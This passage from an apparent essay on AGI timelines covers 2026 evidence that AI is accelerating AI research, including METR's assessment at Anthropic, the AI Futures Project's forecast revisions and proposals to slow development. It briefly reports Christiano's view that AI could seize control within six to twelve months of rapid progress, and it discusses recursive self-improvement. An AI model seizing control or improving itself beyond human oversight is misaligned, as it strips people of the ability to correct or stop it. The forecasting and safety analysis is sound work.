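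| Müller and Bostrom: most human professions, at the level of a typical person | No, since many professions are physical |
| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply than people | No |
| Legg's "full AGI" and Hassabis's AGI: the whole range of human cognition | No |

Legg's lower standard is the hardest to judge. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer work, so it still fails many tasks that people do at their desks. People make mistakes on such tasks too, so a fair comparison requires their scores on the same ones. Hong's experiment is enough to show that AI does not yet meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because a model that is not yet good enough for one research institute cannot outperform most professionals in every office job.

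The autumn's mathematical results bring models closer to the highest standard in one respect, since almost no human could prove a famous conjecture. But a model could prove many more theorems and still fail Hassabis's Einstein Test, which requires it to come up with a new physical theory without being given a statement to prove.

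## 2026: forecasts once AI speeds up its own research

The dates for month-long and year-long tasks assume a steady doubling time. That time could shrink if AI does more of the research that improves AI, because each better model would help build the next one sooner. In 1965 Good described this feedback as the cause of an intelligence explosion. Outsiders got their first detailed evidence on whether the feedback had begun in 2026.

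### When feedback speeds things up

An improvement in AI affects the next one in two ways. It speeds up research, since some of the researchers are now better software. It also uses up an easy idea, so the next improvement takes more work. A simple model compares the two effects:

**time for next doubling = time for last doubling × rise in difficulty ÷ rise in research speed**

Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and every doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research. The outcome then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before:

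| Work compared with the previous doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Accelerating |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slowing |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so the model must fail at some point, though it could hold for several doublings first.

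Doubling the speed of research is a generous assumption, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that includes both inputs:

**speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45**

If AI doubles the labour but the company gets no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. With 1.46 in the model instead of 2, the first row changes from acceleration to a slight slowdown, in which each doubling takes about 3% longer than the last. Whether progress keeps accelerating can therefore depend on fairly small differences in numbers that nobody has measured well.

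Even this formula may overstate how much AI would speed up research, because it assumes that extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Some steps may not speed up at all, and if those steps now take a tenth of research time, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast.

### Faster staff and faster progress

AI that makes researchers 1.7 times as productive does not make progress 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must become to double the pace of progress. The same steps apply to a pace 1.7 times as fast:

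1. **Set aside the growth in training compute.** Bigger training runs supply part of the progress, and faster researchers do not make them grow faster. If software supplies between half and two-thirds of the total, it has to improve about 2 to 2.4 times as fast to make up the difference.
2. **Allow for experiments.** If labour and computing matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers therefore have to work about four to six times as fast.
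3. **Allow for used-up ideas.** Faster progress exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

If researchers become 1.7 times as productive, software progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by only 15% to 20%.

Estimates of the speed-up needed to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of fivefold, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about eightfold. Cotra's guess is tenfold after several months of faster progress. She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one, which is worth more than adding nine colleagues because a larger team has to coordinate. Anthropic had estimated that it would need roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff were reporting.

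According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which is enough to double progress by every estimate except the company's own. But such reports are weak evidence, because someone who uses AI to build a tool in an hour may count the week it would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have spent a week on it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project made its predictions unusually easy to check. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding by early 2027, then take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians were somewhat later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a couple of years before it.

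*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

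At 65% of the pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it slightly later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing and staff would slow. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%. This estimate is crude because it averages very different measures, but few AGI forecasters have published anything comparable that readers can check.

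### The dates move earlier

The group also updated its forecasts during the year. It used a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These were the median dates of two of the forecasters:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
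| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models had continued the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Such a large revision within three months shows that this threshold is a weak point in forecasts that rely on it.

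By August the group preferred a method with a clearer threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

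The starting value was uncertain. An experiment by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low because developers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to about September 2027. This difference is modest compared with the effect of a slower doubling time. In the full forecast in August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070.

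Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from almost four years to fifteen months over a period of seven months. If his predicted date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen by only seven months. New evidence can justify such a change, but the date will probably move again, perhaps in the other direction.

### METR inside Anthropic

The evidence that moved the forecast dates most came from METR in November. METR had sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and examined unpublished data on models, computing and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

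The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

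The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poorer measure of real ability. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more than AI in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AI cannot yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs that this might change soon.

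Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The estimate deserves weight because METR saw far more than the public did, but it covers only one company, and readers must take much of it on trust, which was not true of Bostrom's arithmetic.

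Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

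### Six routes to 2027

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates and concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the scenario that had looked too fast all year. Less than three months before making this estimate, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

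They then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
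| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's own model and keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

After weighing these results, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would satisfy most definitions of AGI, at least for work done on a computer.

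The methods agree more closely than independent ones would because most of them start from Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supplies the figures for how much research AI does, and the staff reports come from the same company. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, several of these dates are too early for the same reason.

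The last method also relies on a model that was probably wrong about something, since it had considered the November speed-up very unlikely. Selecting the model's most extreme simulations does not correct the mistake. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They tried to find out why the model had failed but could not reach a firm conclusion. Their forecast is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but "likely in 2027" suggests more certainty than their methods support.

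### How other forecasters reacted

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought people should have seen the news coming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He was less confident than the AI Futures Project about what would follow. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development.

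Other forecasts from the autumn are similar, although they concern different milestones. Legg gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). If it arrived at the end of 2027, his gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

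Legg and Hassabis work at a company that sells AI, so their forecasts warrant some caution. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano, who argued about Cotra's forecast in 2021, now thinks very rapid progress could begin soon enough for AI to seize control within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause.

### Enough ideas, too few experiments

Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's report, but by late November he had changed his mind about what it implied. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses compute to test ideas before a large training run. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers more ideas worth testing, the company had a strong reason to buy more compute for tests. Tadepalli calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

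The formula shows roughly why. If labour and computing for experiments grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Separating labour's share from the rest matters for a forecast because software can double research labour in a few months, while doubling the number of chips requires money, factories and electricity. A reader might still reasonably credit AI with the whole effect, since it prompted the purchase.

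Better choices could get more out of the available computing. Claude Opus 5.5 already beat human experts at making such choices in TasteVal, and according to Jaffe and Sherburn, that kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is the best reply to Tadepalli, though the evidence comes from eight tasks with measurable goals. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

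Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises the further objection that an AI that is superb at AI research may still need data from other fields before it can outperform experts there, and collecting data about patients, factories or courtrooms takes time. The TasteVal result does not answer this objection, and METR's evidence concerns only AI research. A Superhuman AI Researcher might find ways to learn from less data, as people do, but nobody has yet been able to test one. This is a good reason to treat the 35% to 65% forecast as much less secure than the forecast for AI research alone.

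### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad's case against the singularity relies partly on diminishing returns to research. The standard example is chip-making, where Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Chips went through about 21 doublings in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. In the simple model, if software ideas became harder to find at the same rate, AI research would still accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing for experiments, because 1.14 is well below 1.46. The comparison is loose because nobody knows whether software follows the pattern of chips. Each improvement also speeds up research by less when AI does only part of it.

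Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, before there was much evidence of AI speeding up its own development. He argued against claims of sustained, very fast growth, and diminishing returns may well prove him right eventually. But a forecast of AGI only needs the acceleration to last a few doublings, and it doesn't need any acceleration if the ordinary trend reaches AGI first.

### Slow adoption and the long forecasts of 2025

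The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions need time to change how they work. Electricity is a good precedent. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a power source in the US economy until 1920.

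The argument about slow adoption mainly concerns what happens after a capable AI exists. A system could be an AGI even if most hospitals refused to use it. Slow adoption could delay the invention of AGI only by leaving developers short of money for chips, and so far the money has come quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

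Some researchers also expected the technology itself to take decades. Ege Erdil argued this in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), partly because he doubted that AI could speed up its own research much without far more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's calculation gives that doubt some support, but METR's estimate suggests that AI has sped up AI research substantially anyway.

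The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a shorter timeline in 2025, but still gave only even odds that AI would learn office jobs as easily as a person by 2032, because models did not learn from experience on the job. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their median forecast of 2050 in the spring, months before METR's report.

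### Who has been too slow?

In October Todd compared recent forecasts, including his own, with eighteen months of progress. Most had been too slow:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
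| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that advances they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

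He blames his forecasting errors on two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small early gains. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% looks negligible but is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The record is short and mostly covers things that are easy to count. The same forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Still, his rule for company leaders gives a useful margin of error. If AGI took three times as long as Hassabis's two to three years, it would arrive between 2032 and 2035, well within fifteen years.

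### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

On 30 November, in a second part of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. He wants the law to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

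Modellers expect these steps to have small effects. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller research projects would continue during the delay, and the later training run could use their discoveries.

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Researchers lose little while they wait because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are rough, since the forecasting model had just failed to predict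 the November speed-up, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change a forecast measured in decades.

Critics want much more than the 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so a sufficient slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

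If Tadepalli is right about experiments, governments could slow progress more effectively by limiting the computing that companies use for research than by making them wait to use a finished model. But to push AGI from 2028 to beyond 2046, they would have to delay it by eighteen years. The 126-day delay from a 60-day waiting period is about 2% of that.
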